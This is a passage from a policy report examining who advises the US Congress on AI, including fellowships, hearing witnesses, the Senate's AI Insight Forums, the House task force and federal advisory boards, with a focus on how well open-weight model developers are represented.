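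| Programme | Fellows | Background | Host offices in Congress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, 2026 | 16 arrived, 15 listed as placed | Mixed, including defence technology, data science and climate | 8 Democratic, 6 Republican, 1 unspecified | TechCongress |
| AAAS AI cohort, 2023 | 6 | Five had PhDs, and two had worked for big tech companies | 4 Democratic, 2 Republican | Bordelon |
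| Horizon | More than 80 since 2022, and 35 more in 2026 | Mostly AI and biotechnology | 9 Republican, 6 Democratic | Horizon Institute for Public Service; Washington Examiner |

Horizon's totals include people at federal agencies and think tanks, so Horizon isn't necessarily the largest programme in Congress. The AAAS count lists the Senate Banking Committee as Democratic because a Democrat chaired it. TechCongress says it sends the same number of fellows to each party over their terms.

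The right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship that trains mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration, according to Transformer. It can teach staffers about open-weight models, but it doesn't bring in anyone who has built one.

### The 2023 Politico investigations

Politico published two investigations of these programmes. The October one reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised it for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's AI work with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just announced a plan to license AI developers.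 His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

In December Bordelon reported that the AAAS cohort's fellows worked for Heinrich, Rounds, Kelly, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and the Senate Banking Committee. Heinrich and Rounds, who helped organise the Senate's closed AI forums that autumn, therefore had fellows from both programmes.

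Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He said most people would object if large banks funded staff who worked on the Banking Committee. Other critics worried that Open Philanthropy's fellows would draw Congress's attention away from biased or inaccurate systems already in use and towards speculative long-term risks.

Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said Horizon had started and run the fellowship as a consultant to Open Philanthropy until it could set up its own legal entity. He denied that the funder had any say in screening, training or placing fellows, according to The New American, a conservative magazine hostile to Open Philanthropy. The two had been close, since Open Philanthropy once advertised a technology policy fellowship under its own name.

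Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. It also says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. AAAS similarly said that the companies couldn't influence who joined its cohort or where fellows were placed. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI said they had played no part in selection or placement.

These replies answer the charge that a funder hand-picked someone for a senator's office, but they don't rule out self-selection. People who worry about catastrophic AI risks may be more likely to apply to a programme whose first funder shares that worry, even if nobody tells them to. However, each host office interviews candidates and can reject them.

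A Wyden aide said congressional offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed" and that fellowships were an essential way to recruit experts, though Congress would need fewer fellowships if it had more money. Zach Graves called company-branded fellowships "very problematic" but considered the AAAS and TechCongress fellowships a valuable stopgap.

Bordelon's December article shows who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it doesn't connect any of them to a clause, amendment or memo about open-weight models. Lazzaro's and The New American's accounts of the October investigation don't either. Blumenthal's office is the most suggestive case, because it had both a fellow who used to work at OpenAI and a licensing plan. But Blumenthal could have wanted licences anyway, and showing that the fellow influenced him would require a dated draft or testimony from someone who was there.

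The evidence is a little stronger on computer chips. The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon's profile of one fellow describes her work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks, who had also hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill that would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether that fellow had helped shape the bill.

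### Would licensing favour large firms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised the licensing plan that Blumenthal was developing with Senator Josh Hawley. A licensing regime requires developers to get the government's permission to train or release certain models. Raji argued that only some companies could comply. The New American quotes her as saying, "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further."

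Her argument depends on how compliance costs vary with a developer's size. A licence application might require safety tests, lawyers and extensive records, and much of that would cost about the same however much the model earned. OpenAI could spread the cost over its paying customers, but EleutherAI couldn't because it gives its models away.

Open-weight developers might have a further problem, which Raji's quoted remarks don't mention. If the regulator licensed only companies that can monitor how people use a model and withdraw it if it proves dangerous, closed developers could promise to do this, but open ones couldn't, just as they couldn't carry out the shutdown order. The rule would exclude even an open developer that can afford many lawyers, such as Meta.

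Levine argued the opposite about costs. He said rules that applied only to the most advanced models would burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and leave start-ups and independent researchers free to build less dangerous systems.

Whether Raji or Levine is right depends on where the law sets its threshold. If it required a licence only for models that cost more than $100 million to train, EleutherAI would be exempt and Levine's point would hold for it. But the AI Alliance's worry about start-ups that depend on large companies' releases would remain, so a high threshold protects small developers who train their own models better than those who modify somebody else's.

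According to The New American, Raji also thought Open Philanthropy supported licensing to protect the leading firms in its network. That claim about motive needs separate evidence, because someone who sincerely fears advanced AI could also support licensing and accept that it would reduce competition.

### Fellows with open-source experience

At least one current fellow has built open-source software for a living. Rae Moar worked at Google on testing infrastructure for Linux, the open-source operating system kernel, and wrote a testing standard that developers now use worldwide, according to TechCongress' profile *Rae Moar*. She works on AI, privacy and cybersecurity for the Democratic staff of the House Oversight Committee.

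Moar's experience should help with a shutdown clause, because anyone who has worked on Linux knows that its developers can't recall the copies other people run. But she isn't there to represent open-source developers, and her profile doesn't mention releasing AI model weights, where the dispute over misuse is much sharper than it is for Linux.

A group with a stake in open-source software can also sponsor fellows. The Bitcoin Policy Institute placed four in congressional offices in January 2026, two with Republican senators and one with a House member from each party. Congress needs expertise in open-source technology, among other subjects, according to *BPI's Inaugural Cohort of Congressional Fellows*. The institute's fellows are there to help with digital-asset legislation, but an open-source AI group could copy the model. At Horizon's full salary, four fellows would cost $452,000 a year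 before training and administration. Meta could easily pay that, but a volunteer collective would need a donor. The fellows would also face the same conflict-of-interest complaint as other externally funded fellows.

There isn't much public evidence of what fellows believe. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against overly burdensome regulation. Serena Booth, a computer scientist in Wagstaff's cohort, later published a paper arguing that strong consumer protection is a defence for AI safety. These examples suggest that fellows' views differ, but they don't show how many fellows would defend open weights, because how much someone worries about AI doesn't determine their position on that question.

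State legislatures handle a great deal of AI legislation but have fewer such programmes. Legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills by June 2026, according to Transformer. In October 2025, TechCongress's partner, S&T Impact Advisory Group, presented a map of existing and planned science fellowships in 19 states. Organisers from 14 states met that month and named fundraising as their biggest difficulty, TechCongress reported. A state drafter is therefore less likely than a congressional one to have a fellow nearby who can explain what happens after a model is downloaded.

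### Courses, trips and company briefings

Outside groups also teach staff who already work in Congress. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI runs an annual boot camp for them. *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, describes the university's bipartisan programme for staff who develop policy, draft legislation or oversee agencies. Staff who take a course keep the same employer, which avoids the conflict of having an outsider pay their salary, but a course can't give them years of engineering experience. Its value to open-source developers depends on whether the teachers explain how openly released models differ from hosted ones.

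Companies often teach members of Congress and their staff about AI themselves. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that in 2024 industry lobbyists were briefing them with slides and papers because universities, think tanks and nonprofits were struggling to keep up with the technology. Such a briefing can mislead even when it is accurate. If a company demonstrates how quickly it can cut off a customer's access to its own model, for example, a staffer may leave thinking that every developer can do the same.

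Some staff get these lessons on sponsored trips. Moore (2025) reported in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* that congressional aides attended conferences and company tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX in August 2025. The Innovative Future Collective has since taken staff to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. Moore (2026) reported in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* that 12 of the collective's 15 advisers are current or recent corporate lobbyists. At least six of them lobby for AI companies such as OpenAI or for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The collective says the trips let lawmakers see directly what AI can do.

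A trade group's institute flew a dozen aides to Austin in May 2026 for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. The aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative director for Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that July. Four days after the aides returned, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that would stop states from enacting new AI rules for three years. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the trade group praised the draft.

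The trip is an unlikely source of the text, even though the timing looks bad, because 269 pages of legislation take longer than four days to write. It could more easily have affected the advice that the same subcommittee lawyers later had to give members on changing the draft.

The trips include some firms that profit from open models, such as Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz. Community developers are at a greater disadvantage, because a volunteer group that works online has no campus to tour and no budget for flights. A staffer could therefore hear a good case for open weights on one of these trips, but only from large companies and their investors.

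### A fellow whom the office recruits itself

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, the Kill Switch bill's Republican sponsor, is recruiting an AI fellow for his own staff in the Congress that begins in January 2027. No House member appears to have personal staff who work only on AI, according to *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026). Most offices rely on committee staff for technical knowledge. The majority party hires most of those staff, so a party that loses the House loses most of its say over who they are.

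Moran isn't on the committees that matter most for AI legislation, which gives him more reason to want his own expert. He is looking for expertise in AI, policy research or national security, so the job could go to someone who has never trained or released a model.

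## Hearings, the Senate's closed forums and the House task force: who was invited

Unlike fellows, who each advise one office, mostly in private, hearing witnesses speak to a whole committee, usually in public, and anyone can look up their names afterwards. This makes hearings and expert panels the easiest places to count how often Congress hears from open-source developers and from people who build models.

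### How a committee picks witnesses

A House witness needs an invitation from the committee to testify, according to the Congressional Research Service's (CRS) *House Committee Hearings* (2015), and so does a Senate witness. Senate committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and then the chair usually sends a formal letter of invitation, according to CRS's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Staff can consider only people they know of, can find in time or hear about from others, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

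The chair has the final say on witnesses, but on every Senate committee except Appropriations, minority members can call their own on at least one day of a hearing if most of them ask the chair before the hearing ends. They seldom invoke this rule formally, because the two parties usually agree on a witness list. An open-source developer can therefore seek an invitation from either party, which helps on an issue that doesn't divide neatly along party lines. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may choose to hear only one.

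Senate witnesses normally submit a written statement at least a day ahead, then summarise it aloud and take questions. In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter inviting Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to testify about export controls, with five minutes for opening remarks. After a hearing, members can also send written questions, known as questions for the record, and the committee can publish the answers.

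In five minutes of oral testimony, a witness can warn that a shutdown clause would outlaw open releases, but probably can't go through a bill's definitions. The written statement can cover those, since committees seldom limit its length, and staffers can consult it while redrafting the clause. A volunteer developer doesn't necessarily need a travel budget, since committees may reimburse some of a witness's expenses, but getting invited is harder than paying for the trip.

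### Who usually testifies

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, catalogues 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 and sorts them by employer into 18 types. Federal officials made up 25% of the witnesses. Another 8.9% came from corporations, 8.5% from think tanks and universities, 7.5% from nonprofits, 6.5% from trade associations and 2.3% from labour unions.

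These categories can't show how often open-source developers testify, because a witness from EleutherAI would be counted under nonprofits, and witnesses from Hugging Face and OpenAI would both be counted under corporations. But the research does show when a committee is likely to want each type of witness.

Ban and colleagues found that House committees invited more witnesses to hearings on a specific bill than to hearings with no bill attached. They also invited relatively more witnesses from unions, trade associations and membership groups to the hearings on a bill, and relatively fewer federal officials, researchers and corporations. The political scientists argue that a chair without a bill is still learning about the subject, while a chair with one wants to know who will support or oppose it.

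This could put community developers at a disadvantage. EleutherAI's knowledge is most useful once a bill has text to correct, but by then the committee is looking for groups that represent many voters or businesses. A volunteer collective has neither a membership list nor a trade association's contacts. The study didn't test this possibility and ends before the recent wave of AI bills, so its findings are only a reason to examine hearings with bill text separately from other hearings.

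The number of witnesses has also fallen to roughly a fifth of its late-1970s peak, which probably makes it harder for a small group to get a place.

Ban and colleagues compared witnesses' contributions by counting words associated with analysis in House testimony. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923 words. The count measures vocabulary rather than accuracy, so a witness can describe a shutdown clause in analytical language and still get it wrong.

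The House committees on science and on energy and commerce had both relied heavily on the Office of Technology Assessment. After Congress closed the office in 1995, the share of their witnesses who came from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24% relative to other committees. Ban and colleagues think the committees had needed the office's staff to find and judge scientific witnesses. But the affected group includes only two committees, and Republicans cut committee staff in the same reform, so the office's closure may not explain the whole drop.

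### AI hearings from Altman to Huang

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor. Altman proposed that a new federal agency license the most capable models, though he said he didn't want to slow small startups or open-source projects. None of the three witnesses worked mainly on open models, so the senators heard about the effect on open source from Altman, whose company sold access to closed models.

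Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, testified to the House science committee five weeks later. He argued that open science and open-source software let more people build AI and check it for problems. The other witnesses came from the RAND Corporation, a Georgetown University research centre, a venture capital firm and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence.

In July the Judiciary subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and two leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Congress does, then, hear from technical people at least sometimes. But inviting more researchers doesn't necessarily mean inviting more supporters of open weights. Bengio warned against openly releasing models that become powerful enough to be dangerous.

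Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended open release before the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023. In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to the Senate to testify before the Commerce Committee, along with executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the computing company CoreWeave.

None of the witnesses at these five hearings came from a nonprofit that releases AI models. This is a reason to suspect a pattern, but it doesn't prove one, because the hearings are some of the best known and not a random sample.

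Huang, who supports open models, met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. He declined the June 2026 invitation to testify, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, later complained that he had found time for a private dinner with Senate Republicans but not for public questions.

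In July, Huang used his private access to discuss open models with Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the intelligence committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026). The Chinese startup Moonshot AI had recently released Kimi K3, a powerful open model.

House lawmakers questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang under oath and behind closed doors on December 1, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath*). He told them that open models could support American leadership, safety research and new businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models*. CBS News published his prepared remarks in *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*.

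Two days later Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. Senators from both parties pressed him on whether Nvidia's chips had reached China, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026). The chairman, Tim Scott, said the race for AI was not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott had reason to set that debate aside, because the hearing was about export controls. But since the committee had called Huang to discuss smuggling, his appearance should not be counted as testimony on behalf of open source.

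### The nine closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. In the autumn of 2023 he held nine "AI Insight Forums" with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists who came and what they discussed.

The hosts invited between 15 and 22 main guests to each forum and moderated the discussion. Other senators and their staff could attend, but only the four hosts could ask questions, MeriTalk reported. The forums were closed to reporters and the public. More than 65 senators attended the opening forum on September 13, along with guests such as Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Eight more forums followed, on innovation, jobs, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, catastrophic risks, and national security.

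Senator Elizabeth Warren attended the opening forum, where she called closed sessions for technology executives a "terrible precedent" for writing laws and asked why the hosts had shut out the press. About 60% of the guests at that forum were well-known figures from technology companies, and civil society groups worried about corporate influence. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who attended a later forum, was unhappy with the balance at the first but thought the hosts had since invited a wider range of people.

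Schumer wanted experts to talk to one another and look for agreement "while senators and our staffs and others just listen" (VentureBeat). The four hosts later argued that the format had let people who seldom meet challenge each other candidly, and said the forums were meant to add to committee hearings, not replace them. Axios (2023) had reported beforehand that committee staff would do any substantive work. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected little from the opening forum but said she learned a lot.

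The hosts eventually published the guests' names and links to their written statements, which answers part of the complaint about secrecy. But there is no public transcript, so outsiders can't check what was said, including anything Zuckerberg or Altman may have told the 65 senators about how a shutdown rule would affect open releases.

### Counting the seats

The published lists are enough to count the guests but not their arguments. The count below classifies guests by employer, as Ban and colleagues' did. A seat means one person at one forum, so Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who attended two, counts twice. The series had 165 seats, taking Miller's figure of 22 main guests for the opening forum.

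Each row of the table adds people to the row above.

| Who counts as an open-source interest | People added | Total seats | Share of 165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits that release AI models | Stella Biderman (EleutherAI), Ali Farhadi (Ai2) | 2 | 1.2% |
| Other nonprofits that make or promote open-source software | Mark Surman (Mozilla), Andrew Trask (OpenMined) | 4 | 2.4% |
| Companies built around sharing models | Delangue and Margaret Mitchell (Hugging Face), Ben Brooks (Stability AI) | 7 | 4.2% |
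| Larger companies and investors with a stake in open models | Zuckerberg and Neil Potts (Meta), Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz), Andrew Ng (AI Fund) | 12 | 7.3% |
| Other publishers of open models, and researchers who signed Mozilla's statement on openness | Huang (Nvidia), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Alondra Nelson, Arvind Narayanan, Deborah Raji | 17 | 10.3% |

The share is more than eight times as high under the broadest definition as under the strictest, while the choice of guest list matters much less. The senators' official list has 174 seats because it names nine more people at the opening forum, several of them colleagues of the main guests, including Nick Clegg of Meta. On that list, the share ranges from 1.1% under the strictest definition to 10.3% under the broadest.

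The number of seats that went to open-source interests can be compared with other groups' numbers, though no formula gives the share they deserved. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which mainly sell access to closed models or products built on them, together had 11 seats. That is about the same as the 12 in the table's fourth row and nearly three times the four that went to nonprofits. Labour unions had 13 of the first 127 seats by Miller's count, while the people in the table's first four rows had ten.

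The criticism is therefore right about community developers but doubtful about open source as a whole. Defending the guest list by pointing to Zuckerberg and Andreessen means treating a large company and an investor as substitutes for EleutherAI, although their interests can conflict, for instance over liability.

An attendee's employer is also an imperfect guide to what they said. Potts, who works on Meta's trust and safety policy, attended the forum on elections, and Miller didn't list open weights as a topic there. Miller listed open models as a topic at three forums, on innovation, on privacy and liability, and on transparency. Six of the 12 people in the first four rows attended one of those.

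Which forums the guests attended may matter more than how many guests there were. The main reason to restrict open weights is that a dangerous user or a foreign government could download them. None of the 17 people in the table attended the national security forum, where Miller counted only two civil society groups and one union among 21 guests. Casado and Ng, both investors, were the only people from the table at the forum on catastrophic risks. Senators could have asked Biderman there how a nonprofit decides whether a model is safe to release, but she had attended the innovation forum six weeks earlier instead.

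Nonprofits also had smaller audiences. Delangue and Zuckerberg attended the forum that drew more than 65 senators. For the day Farhadi and Trask took part, Miller listed only five senators besides the four hosts. But staff were also in the room, and they would write any bill.

### Counting technical researchers

One narrow way to check the claim that Congress hears from too few technical people is to count only the guests whose listed job was professor, researcher or scientist in computing, data science or AI. Fifteen guests qualify, or 9% of the seats: Bengio, Renée Cummings, Jodi Forlizzi, Jared Kaplan, Zachary Lipton, Mitchell, Narayanan, Prem Natarajan, Kofi Nyarko, Raji, Cynthia Rudin, Russell, Stoyanovich, Alexander Titus and Suresh Venkatasubramanian.

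This rule leaves out people who do technical work under a different title, such as Biderman, who was listed as an executive director although EleutherAI trains models. Adding her and nine others with technical backgrounds who led organisations or teams (Rumman Chowdhury, Farhadi, Aidan Gomez, Aleksander Mądry, Surya Mattu, Ng, Cathy O'Neil, Max Tegmark and Trask) raises the total to 25, or 15%. Someone else might add or drop a few, since job titles don't show who still writes code.

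Even the larger figure overstates how many guests could describe from experience how a large model is trained and released. Rudin designs models whose reasoning people can follow, and Narayanan studies AI products that don't work. Both kinds of expertise are valuable to a legislator, but neither requires having released a large model and watched others change it.

Five of the 25 (Biderman, Farhadi, Mitchell, Ng and Trask) are among the 12 people in the table's first four rows. Guests with technical experience who also worked for an open-source interest therefore held 3% of the seats.

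### What the guests said about open models

At the innovation forum, guests discussed open models both as a security concern and as a market in which American companies could do well. Some guests wanted a new agency to license all AI. VentureBeat reported that Evan Smith, who runs the supply-chain company Altana, was glad to hear firm objections. He didn't want "five or six companies" to control the technology. Raji had made much the same argument against licensing, so open-source developers weren't the only guests likely to raise it.

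Surman went to the privacy and liability forum expecting others to portray open models as a national security risk. He told Miller he was surprised that the discussion wasn't divisive. Surman thought future security risks were real but that blaming them on open source was a "red herring". A week before the forum, Mozilla had released a statement arguing that tight control of AI models wasn't the only way to protect the public. More than 1,700 people signed it, including employees of Meta and Hugging Face.

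That goes too far, because a developer can't withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was more careful at the same forum. He said both open and closed models carry risks and asked what responsible release would look like.

The forum also discussed liability. Jain described a product in which one company supplies the training data, another makes the model and a third builds the application. He said most guests agreed that the law should hold liable whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. For a downloaded model, that could be either the original developer or the startup that put it into a product, so whoever drafts the law would still have to choose between them.

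Mitchell's forum, on high-impact uses, lasted two hours and had 16 guests, which left less than eight minutes for each. When Miller asked what else she would have liked to discuss, Mitchell mentioned consent and better ways to measure data. She also hoped for rules that protect people, not just corporations. Her seat counts towards Hugging Face in the table, but she was not really there to lobby for the company.

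At the forum on catastrophic risks, Schumer gave 17 guests 30 seconds each to estimate the chance that advanced AI would end in disaster. Russell said that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. He didn't name them, and having an interest doesn't make an estimate wrong. But if the only guests defending open release at a forum on risk are investors, senators can easily dismiss the defence as self-interest. Guests told Miller that those present quickly rejected the theory that big AI companies support regulation to keep out competitors. That theory might have been harder to dismiss if a nonprofit developer had argued for it.

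### One item in the Senate's roadmap

The four hosts published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It made recommendations to Senate committees but contained no bill text. The best-known recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence.

In one item, the senators asked committees to investigate the policy implications of different ways to release AI systems, particularly the differences between closed and "fully open-source" models. They also asked committees to consider the full range of choices in between.

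In this item, the senators asked for more study and proposed neither a licence nor a ban, which open-source developers could accept. However, they listed it under risks rather than innovation, and none of their published summaries of the nine forums mentioned open models, although the subject had come up in at least three forums.

The bracketed phrase is the closest the roadmap comes to showing the influence of someone's advice. Surman had objected to treating the subject as a choice between open and closed, and the senators wrote that there was a spectrum. He may have had this small effect on the text, but many researchers describe model release as a spectrum, and the senators didn't credit anyone. Another guest, OpenMined, published an account of its contributions to the roadmap, but those it claimed were on transparency and explainability, not open weights.

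Other recommendations could affect open models without naming them. The senators asked committees to work out when the government should put export controls on powerful AI systems, and when a system would be dangerous enough to classify as secret. They didn't mention that an export control, like a careless shutdown clause, could effectively ban open release, because someone who posts weights for anyone to download can't keep out foreign users.

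The senators backed a bill that would directly help nonprofit developers by establishing the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers.

Reactions were harsh, though few of the best-known complaints were about open source. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected responses from civil society and industry. Krishna praised the roadmap. Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said he had feared from the start that the process would be a waste of time. In the institute's *Senator Schumer's New AI Roadmap Falls Short*, he also warned that the $32 billion might go to the large corporations that already dominated AI. Schumer defended the process on the Senate floor as a "novel, bipartisan effort" to encourage AI and regulate it before it was too late.

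### The House task force

House leaders set up their own task force in 2024, with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte chaired it, and Ted Lieu was co-chair. The task force published its report that December. It contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024).

The House task force's report has a chapter on open models, "Open and Closed Systems", according to Lawfare's summary. The task force's members acknowledged that people could misuse open models but found only limited evidence for restricting them, according to The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI*. They urged Congress to focus on demonstrable harms and keep evaluating the risks.

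This was a much better result for open-source developers than the Senate's request for a study, because it put the burden of proof on whoever wanted a restriction. Alliance for the Future, a group that campaigns for open-source AI and startups, called the findings on both "excellent" in From the New World's *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech*.

The task force said it gathered information from experts in industry, government, civil society and academia, and included an appendix listing its events. Like GAO's rules on balance, these broad categories don't guarantee open-source developers a place.

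The favourable chapter also doesn't prove that open-source developers persuaded anyone. The task force could have taken its position from the Commerce Department's report that July, which was similarly cautious about restrictions. Its leaders may have needed less persuading than most, since Obernolte had studied AI.

Lieu, at least, seems to have taken the distinction between open and closed models seriously, judging by the exemption in his 2026 shutdown bill. He could have learned why it mattered from a witness, a fellow, a lobbyist or his own staff, but the task force's findings don't show which.

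## Federal advisory boards and calls for public comment

The House task force's position on open models was close to one that the Commerce Department had published five months earlier. Congress can borrow positions from federal agencies because the agencies collect a lot of outside advice, either from panels whose members they choose or from calls for comment that anyone can answer. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI panel with no open-source nonprofit on it. The same year, Commerce asked the public about open-weight models, and EleutherAI replied.

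### How a panel's advice reaches Congress

A federal advisory panel works for a department or the president, so legislators mostly get its advice second-hand. They can read its published recommendations, and staffers can copy them into bills. Officials and panel members also brief congressional offices. Congress sometimes requires a panel to report to it, as it did in the 2020 law that created the National AI Advisory Committee.

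Panel members often also advise Congress directly. Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, IBM's Arvind Krishna and Rumman Chowdhury all attended the Senate's closed forums a few months before joining Homeland Security's board. Legislators who consult a second panel may therefore hear the same opinions again.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most of these panels. It applies when the president or an agency sets up a group that includes outsiders to get its collective advice. The agency must file a charter with the relevant committees of Congress, and the members must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The agency must also announce meetings in advance, normally hold them in public, accept written statements from outsiders and make the panel's papers available. It can close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets, and working groups that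 report to the full panel can usually meet in private.

The law doesn't list which points of view must be represented, so, like GAO's rules on balance, it doesn't guarantee open-source developers a place. Federal courts have disagreed over whether judges can enforce the rule.

The law doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, and the secretary of homeland security can exempt that department's committees. It also doesn't apply to panels Congress convenes for itself, so it didn't require the hosts of the Senate forums to invite people with differing views or to open the meetings to the public.

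### Homeland Security's AI board

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the secretary of homeland security, Alejandro Mayorkas, to create an AI Safety and Security Board under the section of law that allows committees to be exempted. The order called for experts from companies, universities and government, and let Mayorkas choose them.

In April 2024, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members to the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. They were to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure such as pipelines, power grids and internet services, according to the department's announcement, which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduced. Thirteen members ran companies, ten of them technology companies. Six came from universities, think tanks and nonprofits, and three held public office.

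No member worked for a nonprofit that releases AI models or for a company built around sharing them, such as Hugging Face. Huang and Krishna, who ran larger companies that publish open models, held 9% of the seats, close to the 10.3% that open-source interests had at the Senate forums under the broadest definition. Four members led companies that mainly sell closed models or products built on them: Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai.

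Andreessen Horowitz criticized the board in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, which it reprinted on its website. The firm pointed out that no member represented a startup. It said the AI companies on the board were all either giants or funded by giants, and all wanted stronger regulation of models. It argued that they were using safety as an excuse for rules that startups, academics and hobbyists couldn't afford to follow, and compared this to Microsoft once questioning the security of Linux.

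The complaint about startups was fair, but the claim about regulation was too broad. IBM had publicly opposed licensing AI developers and had launched the AI Alliance with Meta in December 2023. The op-ed also relied on quotations from Altman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, of whom only Altman was on the board. Hassabis said that nobody can pull back an open model after release, which is true whatever his motive. The firm had its own financial stake in open models.

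Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, objected in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* that closed developers had a financial incentive to advise against open models "for 'safety reasons'". The board had nobody from a community project to respond to such advice.

Mayorkas said the board needed the "key developers of this extraordinarily powerful tool" because of their experience and their power over how AI develops. He also told reporters that he had deliberately left out social media companies. This excluded Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, for a reason unrelated to open weights.

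The membership of Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also complicates the critics' argument. Four months after joining the board, she argued publicly that California's SB 1047 would harm open-source developers and academic researchers. That September, her startup, World Labs, announced Andreessen Horowitz as one of its investors. If she counts, three of the 22 members had a record of publishing or defending open models, though none of the three ran a volunteer project.

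The board's narrow task also limited the harm it could do, because it advised companies on how to use AI and had no say over who could release a model. Open-source developers could still have helped, since a power company may prefer to run a downloaded model on machines with no internet connection. Krishna could probably have explained that too, because IBM sells software to businesses that run models this way.

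In November 2024 Homeland Security published a framework developed with the board. It divided responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. The framework was voluntary, so it couldn't stop anyone from releasing a model. In January 2025 the Trump administration ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, so the board's members lost their seats after about nine months.

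### The Commerce Department asks the public

Biden's order also required the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models whose weights are widely available. In February 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published dozens of questions and gave people about a month to answer. The questions included how to define "open", what benefits open weights bring, and how much risk they add to the risk from closed models and existing technology.

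The consultation received more than 300 comments, including some from Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. A volunteer group such as EleutherAI could take part without knowing anyone in Washington, but it had to hear about the consultation and have someone with time to write a comment.

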